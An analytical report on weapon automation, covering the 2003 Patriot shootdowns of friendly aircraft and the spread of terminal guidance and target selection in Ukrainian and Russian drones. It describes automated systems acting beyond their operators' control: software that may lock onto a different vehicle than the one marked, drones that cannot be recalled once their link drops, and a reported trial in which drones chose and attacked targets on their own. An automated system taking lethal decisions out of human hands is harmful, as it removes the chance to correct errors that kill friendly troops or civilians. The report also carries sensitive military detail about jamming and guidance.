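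Several assumptions failed at once. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on missiles from all over the world, not the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. The procedures assumed that a friendly aircraft would answer the IFF signal or its crew would know their transponder was faulty. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

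The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It had also not loaded the codes for the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes among eight contributory factors, although they would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

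US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The US and Britain agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but the British inquiry found that the rules did too little to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

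### The precaution before the second shootdown

Commanders then tightened the limits. Hawley reports that they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could keep tracking and classifying targets, but nothing would launch until someone made a launcher ready. The order was meant to give people a chance to check a target again before firing.

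Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his top concerns.

On 2 April, a Patriot shot White down near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's account. One battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

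In Hawley's account, no one gave an order to fire. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and *Machine Failing* describes how this could happen when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the engagement ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and detected White's aircraft instead.

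In all the accounts, operators believed they were watching a missile, but the accounts differ on whether anyone decided to shoot. Hawley describes the mechanism more specifically, and if he is right, the precaution had created a new hazard. With the launchers on standby and the computer on automatic, bringing the launchers to ready now made the system fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The arrangement was at most ten days old. Tightening a limit also changes how crews use a weapon, so it can need testing as much as widening one does.

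Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if nobody acted on the recommendation.

### Which explanation fits?

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defence secretary, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, leaving a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles.

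Crowded airspace helps explain why an unlikely error eventually occurred, but not why the software and crews made it. If software mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights will produce about four false alarms, compared with the nine real missiles. The other Tornado in the pair got home through the same airspace, though it may have looked different to the battery's radar.

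At the observed rate of two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had only about a 5% chance of producing one. That rarity does not excuse the testers, because tests had already exposed the underlying misclassification. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had accompanied a Patriot battery, likewise found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles.

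Faulty identification friend or foe (IFF) explains the loss of the Tornado much better than the loss of the F/A-18. The British inquiry concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the Tornado from being misclassified and fired on. But according to Hawley, the track that led to the death of White, the F/A-18 pilot, did not come from a real aircraft, so there was no transponder to reply.

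In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown, nobody ordered the launch, but according to the British inquiry, the crew decided to fire at the Tornado. In both cases, people relied on a label that the software had supplied. The Army's culture encouraged this, and Hawley summarises that culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

Failures of training are hard to separate from failures of automation. The British inquiry described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Hawley criticises drills that rewarded crews for following routines. An Army general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic," and Hawley doubts that people can stay alert through long uneventful periods and then take control within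 seconds.

*Machine Failing* says more experienced crews probably couldn't have done much with so little time and information. That seems too pessimistic about the Tornado, since waiting would probably have saved it. There is also some evidence that organisations matter. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, uses the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis to show that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

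*Machine Failing* traces the accidents to a development process that brought in users' views only when the design was nearly finished and changes were expensive. This helps explain why known faults remained. But the Army made six software changes in a matter of months around the Gulf War, so it could act quickly on problems it considered urgent, and it seems not to have considered misclassified aircraft urgent until people died.

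The best explanation for both shootdowns is that the classification was unreliable and crews were trained to accept it. The transponder fault triggered one shootdown and the radar interference triggered the other, and heavy traffic gave such faults many chances to occur.

A later trial supports this. In 2006 the Army tested a larger command team and new Patriot software intended to fix many of the problems of 2003. Hawley, whose group took part, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had not reached their training goals before the test, so the results could reflect poor software, poor preparation or both. The Army's evaluators concluded that existing training did not fully prepare operators for the upgraded system. According to Hawley, the request to release the software largely left out the human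 problems.

### What the Patriot achieved, and what happened to the limits

The Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in 2003. The Defense Science Board reports that units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the ballistic missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

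However, the targets were easier than in 1991. In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information points out that they were slower than Scuds, and that Patriots could not cope with low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepts that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, but argues that their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude still made them fairly demanding targets. The Arms Control Association credits the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, with only two of the nine kills, so the older type made most of them.

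Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two (18%) were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25% because it also counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. Neither percentage measures how often the system misidentified an aircraft, since crews may have caught other errors before launch.

After White's death, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, so they needed specific permission for each engagement. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask, and writes that it effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so his view was not tested. In January 2017, nearly 14 years later, he reported that similar restrictions were still in place.

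Other changes were more limited. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. The Army added checks to its engagement decisions, accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and that crews still left the job before becoming truly proficient.

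The stated requirements for testing became more demanding. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, said in 2005 that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E reported that a trial of a later software version ran from May 2012 to January 2013 and ended with a regression test, which normally checks whether changes have broken something that used to work. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

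## How does terminal guidance defeat jamming, and how fast did it spread?

Small attack drones in Ukraine got automatic steering mainly because their pilots kept losing contact with them just before impact, whereas ships and air-defence batteries got automatic modes because people react too slowly. The typical weapon is an FPV (first-person-view) drone, which carries an explosive charge and is flown by a pilot over radio using video from its camera. With terminal guidance, an onboard computer flies the last part of the flight. In its common form, called target lock, the pilot marks an object in the camera picture and the drone steers itself into it.

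### Why the last few hundred metres are the hardest

An FPV drone needs a two-way radio link to carry the pilot's commands out and the video back. Near the target, the drone meets the strongest jamming and descends behind obstacles that block its line of sight to the pilot.

Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200–300 metres. This figure comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for which the Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers. A drone 20 km from its pilot and 200 metres from a jammer is 100 times closer to the jammer. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if both transmitters are equally strong and have a clear path to the drone, the jamming arrives 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's commands.

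The descent makes this worse, because trees, hills and buildings block the signal. Even over flat ground, if the pilot's antenna is two metres high, the curve of the earth cuts off a drone 20 km away once it sinks below about 12 metres. Relays help, but crews don't always have one. A link that survives may still have a delay of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 55 to 85 metres in that time, so a pilot chasing a truck is steering towards its earlier position.

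The drone flies only a short distance without its link to the pilot, though. At 100 km/h, it crosses 250 metres in nine seconds. If it can hold its course towards the right object for that long, it can reach the target without the pilot.

VTC News, a Vietnamese outlet, describes how a Ukrainian crew tried to drive Russian drone operators out of abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Two pilots flying ordinary drones lost control to jamming. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee, a small drone with target lock. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the picture with a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch. The drone lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall.

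### How target lock works, and how it goes wrong

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its system to CSIS. The pilot zooms in on a truck and flips a switch to lock on, which puts a red square around the truck. One algorithm then tracks the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the truck's outline. In principle, the drone keeps steering to hold the truck in the centre of the picture until it reaches it. All of this processing happens on board, so the drone can finish the attack without the pilot's signal. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the jamming starts too late to stop the drone.

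Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a combat video feed from a Ukrainian drone, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The drone loses its signal several times early on. At 56 seconds the screen prompts the pilot to confirm a target, and six seconds later the message changes from "Aim" to "Attacking".

The pilot still has to fly the drone close enough to see a target. If the link fails before that, the drone has no target to lock on to. VGI-9, another widely used system, partly solves this with a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out of the jamming.

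The software can lose a target after locking on to it if smoke or a tree hides the target, the light changes, or something next to it looks similar. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gives an example from January 2024 footage, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

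Software that has lost an object can try to find it again, which engineers call reacquisition. A cautious design searches only near the expected position, for something that closely matches the marked image. A more permissive design accepts any object of a kind it has learned to recognise, such as a truck. Fewer attacks fail with the permissive design, but the software may choose a different truck from the one the pilot marked.

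Software already uses learned categories of objects to refine a target lock. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said his system has a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and other objects (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). If he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts the marker to the car. This helps when the car is the only vehicle in view, but in a column of cars the software might lock onto the wrong one.

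If the software locks onto a different vehicle during reacquisition, that affects how the weapon is classified. US policy treats ordinary target lock as semi-autonomous because the operator selects the target. But the operator didn't select the substituted vehicle, and can't correct the mistake if the link is down. How often this happens is unknown. Defence Matters notes that The Fourth Law and its partner had published no false-lock rates for TFL-1, The Fourth Law's guidance module.

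### What the success rates rest on

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, a category in which it includes terminal guidance, raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20% to about 70–80% (Breaking Defense, 2025). These rates come from interviewees at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them; CSIS did not measure them itself. Companies that sell guidance have an interest in reporting a high success rate.

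If each drone hits with probability *p*, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit.

| Type of attack, with CSIS's figures | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap FPV drones | 10–15% | 7–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| General range without guidance | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| General range with guidance | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

CSIS reports that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the upper end of its range for unguided drones, since going from 10% to 70% is a sevenfold increase. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the improvement is 1.4- to 2.7-fold, so much of the benefit may come from replacing skill that most crews lack. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in a day or less.

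The formula also wrongly treats attempts under jamming as independent. A jammer that brings down the first drone will probably bring down the second and third as well. Some targets can be hit only by a guided drone, as Mex said of a 20 km strike on what looked like a Russian tank.

A hit doesn't always destroy the target. Operators told CSIS that the systems strike within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thinnest. When the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker spot.

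Terminal guidance is probably worth its price even if its makers exaggerate its benefits. Yaroslav Azhniuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, claims that the TFL-1 module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10% to the cost (Hubina 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*). The first mass-produced drone with the module cost 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450. At the midpoints of CSIS's hit-rate ranges, guidance cuts the cost of a hit from about $2,700 to $600. But the 10% surcharge pays for itself if the hit rate rises by just a tenth, for example from 15% to 16.5%.

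Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported a more systematic test in September 2026. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes the first large trial of automatic guidance under a single scenario. Each of seven makers had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six makers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice. A system that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing, so six passes suggest that most of these systems hit more often than that. But the ministry's description doesn't mention jamming, and each maker had too few attempts to confirm a hit rate of 70 or 80%.

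### From a test algorithm to routine orders

Ukrainian developers were working on lock-on software by mid-2023. *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (Axe, 2026) reports that at least one company, Twist Robotics, had tested a targeting algorithm before that summer. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year, according to CSIS. *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in the Christian Science Monitor, also found dozens of systems in use but only in a small part of the fleet.

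Terminal guidance spread more widely once it came in add-on modules that makers could fit to drones they were already producing. Hubina (2025) reports in *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* that pilots of Ukraine's 58th brigade started flying with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module in March 2025, four months before the company presented it publicly. In September, another company's drone went into mass production with the module. RBC-Ukraine reported that the defence ministry had certified the module, that around 20 brigades used it and that it cost $50 to $100.

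With The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module, a person still finds and marks every target. The module then completes the attack, even if it loses contact with the pilot. In April 2026, *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone* (Smith, 2026) reported that another TFL-1 drone had received the official code that opens the way to large state orders. By July, drone makers were fitting The Fourth Law's modules to tens of thousands of drones a month, according to a Ukrainian outlet cited by DroneXL (2026).

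Bumblebee, from a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, spread at about the same time. According to a manufacturer's pamphlet cited in the AI Incident Database, Bumblebees had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The database adds that pilots claimed thousands more afterwards. The "over 70%" direct-hit rate in DroneXL (2026) also comes from a sales pamphlet. Bumblebee's software can highlight soldiers, vehicles and bunkers before the pilot notices them, but in the Borysivka attack the crew confirmed the target before handing over control.

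*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that FPV drones were the first to get such guidance on a large scale, from 2025, followed by longer-range fixed-wing drones. From spring 2026, the longer-range drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles from the front. One of them is the Hornet, which is made by Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy and which Ukraine has used since spring 2025. An unnamed defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes involved AI guidance. The figure is weakly supported because it comes from a single source.

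*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that the Hornet's pilot sees on-screen prompts showing what kinds of object the software has detected, then chooses which one to attack. Shumlianskyi relies heavily on Russian examinations of wreckage, including reports that the automatic lock sometimes missed because it failed to allow for small obstacles. In some cases a Hornet changed target and attacked infantry, though the reports don't establish whether a person or the software made the change.

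Target lock also helps the Hornet when a steep dive cuts its communication link. The drone can communicate through a Starlink terminal, and diving steeply sometimes turns the antenna away from the satellite, a Ukrainian analyst told Business Insider, according to UNIAN. Makers developed target lock to counter jamming, but it is also useful wherever a link is unreliable, including on roads far from any jammer.

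Terminal guidance spread next to interceptor drones, which attack other drones. F-Drones, a Ukrainian company, began testing it on the LITAVR interceptor in 2025. The company has built it into every new LITAVR since March 2026 and is upgrading older ones, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). The price stayed at 83,000 hryvnias, so units no longer have to decide whether to pay extra for guidance. The operator confirms the target by eye from up to 2 km away and presses "Intercept". After that, the operator can only adjust the thrust or detonate the drone.

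The defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, which is the best sign of growth across the war as a whole. The ministry gave no starting number, so we can infer little from this about what share of all strikes used guidance. It maintains that a human still decides on each strike.

### Whether an operator can call off the attack

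CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the automatic functions, but they can do so only while the link works. LITAVR has the clearest published way to stop an attack after the drone locks onto a target, since its operator can blow it up in the air. At its top speed of 300 km/h, the interceptor takes 24 seconds to cover 2 km, which gives the operator some time to notice a mistake. Public descriptions of TFL-1, Bumblebee and the Hornet mostly cover how the attack continues and include little about how to cancel it. Wreckage shows that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, but Shumlianskyi doesn't specify what triggers it.

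Once an ordinary target-lock drone loses its link, it continues to its target and nobody can recall it. Target lock is therefore most useful when the operator can't intervene. If soldiers near the target surrender or a civilian car pulls up beside it, the operator may not see this happen.

The time between the pilot's last decision and the strike has grown. CSIS reports that the distance at which software recognises targets rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. A drone at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36. In those 36 seconds, a vehicle at 80 km/h, the fastest that TFL-1's makers claim it can follow, travels 800 metres. The pilot still marks one object, and no order needs to change, but the last human decision now comes earlier and has to remain correct for longer. If nobody reviews this change, it is a fairly clear route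 to autonomy creep.

Designers can also make a weapon stop working when it loses contact with its operator. Blaze, an interceptor from the Latvian company Origin Robotics, which supplies Ukraine, finds and follows its target automatically after a person has approved the attack. UNIAN reports that it destroys itself if its link drops, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop the interceptor. Trophy similarly shuts down on unmanned vehicles that lose contact, which leaves them without its protection.

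### Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control

Fibre-optic drones also avoid jamming, but without leaving any more decisions to the machine. Each drone unrolls a thin cable that carries commands and video instead of radio. TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* describes these drones as immune to jamming and less affected by terrain. The pilot flies the drone all the way and can turn it away until the last moment. The Atlantic Council says they can reach more than 30 km and that Russian ones helped make Ukraine's position in the Kursk region untenable before it withdrew in March 2025.

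Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones partly because target lock worked badly at first. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both had trouble with machine learning at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre instead. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through state contracts in 2025, and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026. The 2026 deliveries average at least 86,000 a month, probably comparable with the reported output of drones carrying The Fourth Law's modules.

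In September 2025, Azhniuk expected most front-line drones to have systems like his within six to nine months. But a year later, 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used were fibre-optic, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Unless many of these drones also carry terminal guidance, his forecast was wrong for that force.

Jamming made the ordinary radio link unreliable, but it didn't compel either army to delegate the last stretch of an attack, because commanders could either replace the link or do without it. Cost and supply influence the choice. Fibre-optic drones carry less, a cut cable disables them, and sharp price rises for components have put contracts at risk. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a drone commander in the Guard's Khartiia unit said that direct state supply covered at most about a third of units' demand.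 A guidance module costs less than $100 and helps an inexperienced pilot hit a moving truck, which a cable does not. A cable is hardly practical for a Hornet 160 km behind the front or an interceptor chasing another drone at 300 km/h.

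## Have drones moved from finishing a strike to choosing the target?

With target lock or a fibre-optic cable, the pilot still chooses the target. By some accounts, a few Ukrainian and Russian drones now choose it themselves, within an area or a class of object that someone set before launch. These accounts vary widely in quality, partly because people use "autonomous" for anything from steering without satellite navigation to searching a district for something to hit.

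### Five rungs between following and searching

The ladder below orders the intermediate steps by how much of the search the software does.

| Rung | What a person still decides | What human judgment is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Following a marked object | Which object to attack | The chance to call off the attack once the link drops |
| Reacquisition | Which object to attack at first | Checking that the object the drone finds again is the same one |
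| Suggested targets | Whether to attack an object that the software has highlighted | The first look at the whole scene |
| Class search | The area, the kind of object and the time | Whether this particular object is a proper target, and who is near it |
| Open search | When to launch, and roughly in which direction | Where the attack may happen and what it may hit |

The order does not strictly follow the level of danger. A drone that suggests targets does more searching than one that finds a truck again after losing it behind a tree, but the pilot can reject its suggestions. When the signal is jammed, the pilot cannot correct a drone that has picked up the wrong truck.

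Ukrainian units can already buy drones that suggest targets. In UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the maker, TAF Industries, says the module draws rectangles around possible targets, recognises different classes of vehicle and attacks once the operator confirms. A TAF manager says it highlights targets that the pilot might otherwise miss. A Ukrainian in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* enthusiastically makes the same point, saying that you may not see the target at all, but the software detects it from a kilometre away and puts a box around it. A pilot who can't see the object can't check the software's suggestion before approving it.

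Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian autonomous weapons, summarises research by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, on how operators may trust the software over their own assessment, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. In the extreme case, the operator presses the button without assessing anything, and the weapon works much like one that selects its own targets.

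The largest step is from suggested targets to class search, because nobody then looks at the particular object before the drone attacks it. The ICRC makes the same distinction. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC says that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. US policy also classifies a weapon as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous once it takes this step.

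Recognition errors also matter more in a class search, because the software examines many objects instead of one. Suppose a search area holds 5 army trucks and 45 civilian ones, and the software flags 90% of the army trucks but also 10% of the civilian ones. On average it flags 4.5 of each, so half of the trucks it might attack are civilian. The same software does far less harm with target lock, because the pilot has already picked out an army truck. Even a correct label may not be enough, because recognising an army truck doesn't reveal whether it is carrying prisoners.

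In an open search, the unit sets no boundary, so only fuel or battery life limits how far the drone can search. Real cases can fall between the top two rungs, for example when a unit sets an area but no class of object.

### Ukraine: picking the object, or only the area

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final "target groups" on their screens. Each drone could correct its path after losing the radio signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with computer vision. By this account, the drones followed the operators' selections and perhaps helped to rank the targets. The term "target groups" makes it somewhat unclear whether operators selected each aircraft individually. This matters less for parked bombers than for trucks on a road, because something that looks like a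 bomber on a military airfield is unlikely to be anything else.

The evidence for how autonomous Spiderweb's drones were is an analyst's description, unsupported by mission logs or code. It establishes that the drones could continue after losing their signal, but not how many had to.

The defence ministry's June 2026 description of its long-range strikes suggests that some drones now choose their target within a designated area. These "middle strike" drones attack Russian supply lines up to 200 km behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* describes the sequence. An operator flies the drone to a designated target grid, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. The system works out its location by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then looks for military equipment that resembles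 its training images. When it recognises a valid target, it automatically assigns a tracking marker and steers the drone into a dive.

Taken literally, this is a class search, in which a person chooses the grid and the software chooses the vehicle. But the description may leave out a step in which the operator confirms the marker. The pilot of the Hornet, one of the drones in this campaign, reportedly chooses the target.

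Hindustan Times reports a weaker version of the ministry's later assurance about human decisions, in which a human decides to use the technology. A commander makes that decision by sending a drone to search a grid, so this version would be true even if the drone chose the target.

The ministry also claims that the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but its description gives no error rates. Russian crews have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the recognition software, which suggests that they take it seriously. The stripes don't show whether the software chooses targets, though, because they might equally hinder software that only suggests them. Since the description is an official statement of how the system is supposed to work, it is fairly good evidence of what the ministry accepts in principle but weak evidence of what happened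 in any particular strike.

Ukrainian practitioners have been more cautious. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, one expert says that operators will not disappear in the short or medium term. He warns that if a drone has to fly 200 km on its own, a system error could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, says that its systems can recognise a target and make the final approach after a long loss of communication, but that at this stage a human still has to be involved. The article's summary is that software can head for the object that best matches a stored image, but cannot yet choose which vehicle to hunt.

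Another expert in the same article disagrees. He says that AI selects and recognises the targets in practically all the footage Ukrainian units publish of long-range strikes on Russian logistics, and that a drone can carry a database of tanks, armoured vehicles and special transport and do its task independently. He infers this from footage, which seldom shows what the operator saw or pressed.

People who say that a human remains in control and people who say that AI selects the targets may be describing the same flight. The expert who insists on the operator's role says the operator guides the drone to the target's area, where the drone "begins searching for and identifying it independently". This could mean that the drone finds a vehicle the operator has already picked out, which is reacquisition. It could also mean that the drone looks for any vehicle of the right kind, which is a class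 search, and then the operator is needed only to choose the area.

Makers' statements also leave a gap between what the software can do and how it is used. Yaroslav Azhniuk of The Fourth Law told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that such software can autonomously navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. But his company's Lupynis drone, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, takes over only for the last 500 metres, so even if its software did choose the target, it could choose only from what was already nearby. Azhniuk also says that a human ultimately decides how to use the tool.

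### The "Terminator" trial

The boldest claim about Ukraine concerns a single trial. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) relies on Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who supplied the technology and spoke to the magazine at an embassy press event. The Lithuanian outlet Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) relays that a Ukrainian unit launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones flew 3–5 km over about ten minutes, then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. They had no link to anyone and sent back no video.

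Afterwards, the Ukrainians checked the area with piloted drones. According to Kokhanovskyy, they found that the ten drones in the trial had hit several soldiers and a truck. Nobody had recorded the attacks, so people inferred that the ten drones were responsible, although artillery, mines and piloted drones also killed soldiers on that stretch of front. Kokhanovskyy was not present and did not name the unit. The defence ministry did not answer questions about the trial.

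The date is uncertain too. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts the trial around mid-2024, but Kokhanovskyy placed it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. Small Wars Journal treats the claim as unconfirmed. Other coverage, such as Шподарева's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (2026), retells the same interview, so it isn't independent evidence.

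Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would destroy everything they found in the area the unit set. If he is right, the unit apparently set no class of target, which would be closer to open search than anything else reported from Ukraine. The claim to be first is about killing people. Lrytas mentions reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones had found and attacked vehicles such as tanks without human help, with no confirmed deaths.

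Kokhanovskyy has an interest in telling a dramatic story about his technology, but he also said, against that interest, that this was a test and that his side never put the system into wider use. Company sources at the same event said that at the time the Ukrainian authorities forbade AI in the final stage of an attack. Even if every detail is true, the trial is evidence only that one unit once tried this, not that Ukrainian units do it now.

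### Why a capable computer proves so little

Claims about Russian drones usually start from wreckage. The people who dismantle a drone didn't build it and aren't selling it, so their claims are more independent than its maker's. But wreckage mainly shows what a drone could do, rather than what it did.

An onboard computer with a camera can do at least three jobs. It can work out the drone's position by comparing the ground with stored images, hold a course towards an object that an operator has marked (target lock), or recognise and choose objects by itself. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already doing the first in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute. Today a computer the size of a credit card can do it, and hardware of similar power can handle target lock. Recognising and classifying targets needs a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small commercial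 model. But a Jetson can also do the simpler jobs, so finding one in a drone isn't enough to tell which job it did.

The Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, is a long-range attack drone that mostly follows a route programmed before launch. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency told UNITED24 Media that it had found an Nvidia Jetson computer and upgraded video streaming in a captured Geran with the board number MS001. The agency wrote of "potential" AI capabilities. Tom's Hardware relayed a Ukrainian military official's much stronger claim that this drone identifies targets on its own. The hardware supports the agency's wording better than the official's. If anything, the video streaming counts slightly against machine selection, because it could let a distant operator see and choose the target.

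A year later, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, gave a similar assessment. tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* reports his view that Chinese-made cameras on Russian drones can find a target and keep it in view, but that software that chooses the target and decides to attack was still in early combat testing on both sides. Russian soldiers have posted videos with coloured frames around buildings and vehicles, but nobody has independently verified them, and a frame looks the same whether the software is suggesting a target to an operator or is about to attack it.

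Beskrestnov has also reported a variant called Geran Seeker, with automatic recognition and guidance. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Russia appears to have used it widely in the Zaporizhzhia region. In December 2026, the American analyst Rob Lee said that Russia was attacking Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). "AI-equipped" could mean image-based navigation or something more advanced. These expert assessments make it likely that some Gerans have automatic recognition, but they don't establish who chose the target.

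Successful strikes on moving vehicles don't prove that drones find their own targets either. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates can't follow a moving train, but a person can steer a drone to one remotely. In *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that Russian units struck vehicles on a highway up to 100 km from the front in January 2026, chiefly because they had fitted drones with Starlink terminals that let people watch and steer them. Relays between drones extended the range of other links. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on 1 February. Similar strikes after that date are a little harder to explain by remote control, but the relays remained, and Russian units were looking for substitutes for Starlink.

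A missing antenna is stronger evidence, because nobody can have chosen the target during the flight if the drone had no means of communication. But somebody might still have chosen it before launch by loading a building's coordinates. To show that the drone selected the target, investigators therefore need to rule out a communication link and find software set up to pick targets, or behaviour that neither coordinates nor a pilot can explain.

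### Lancet and Molniya: mostly one marked object

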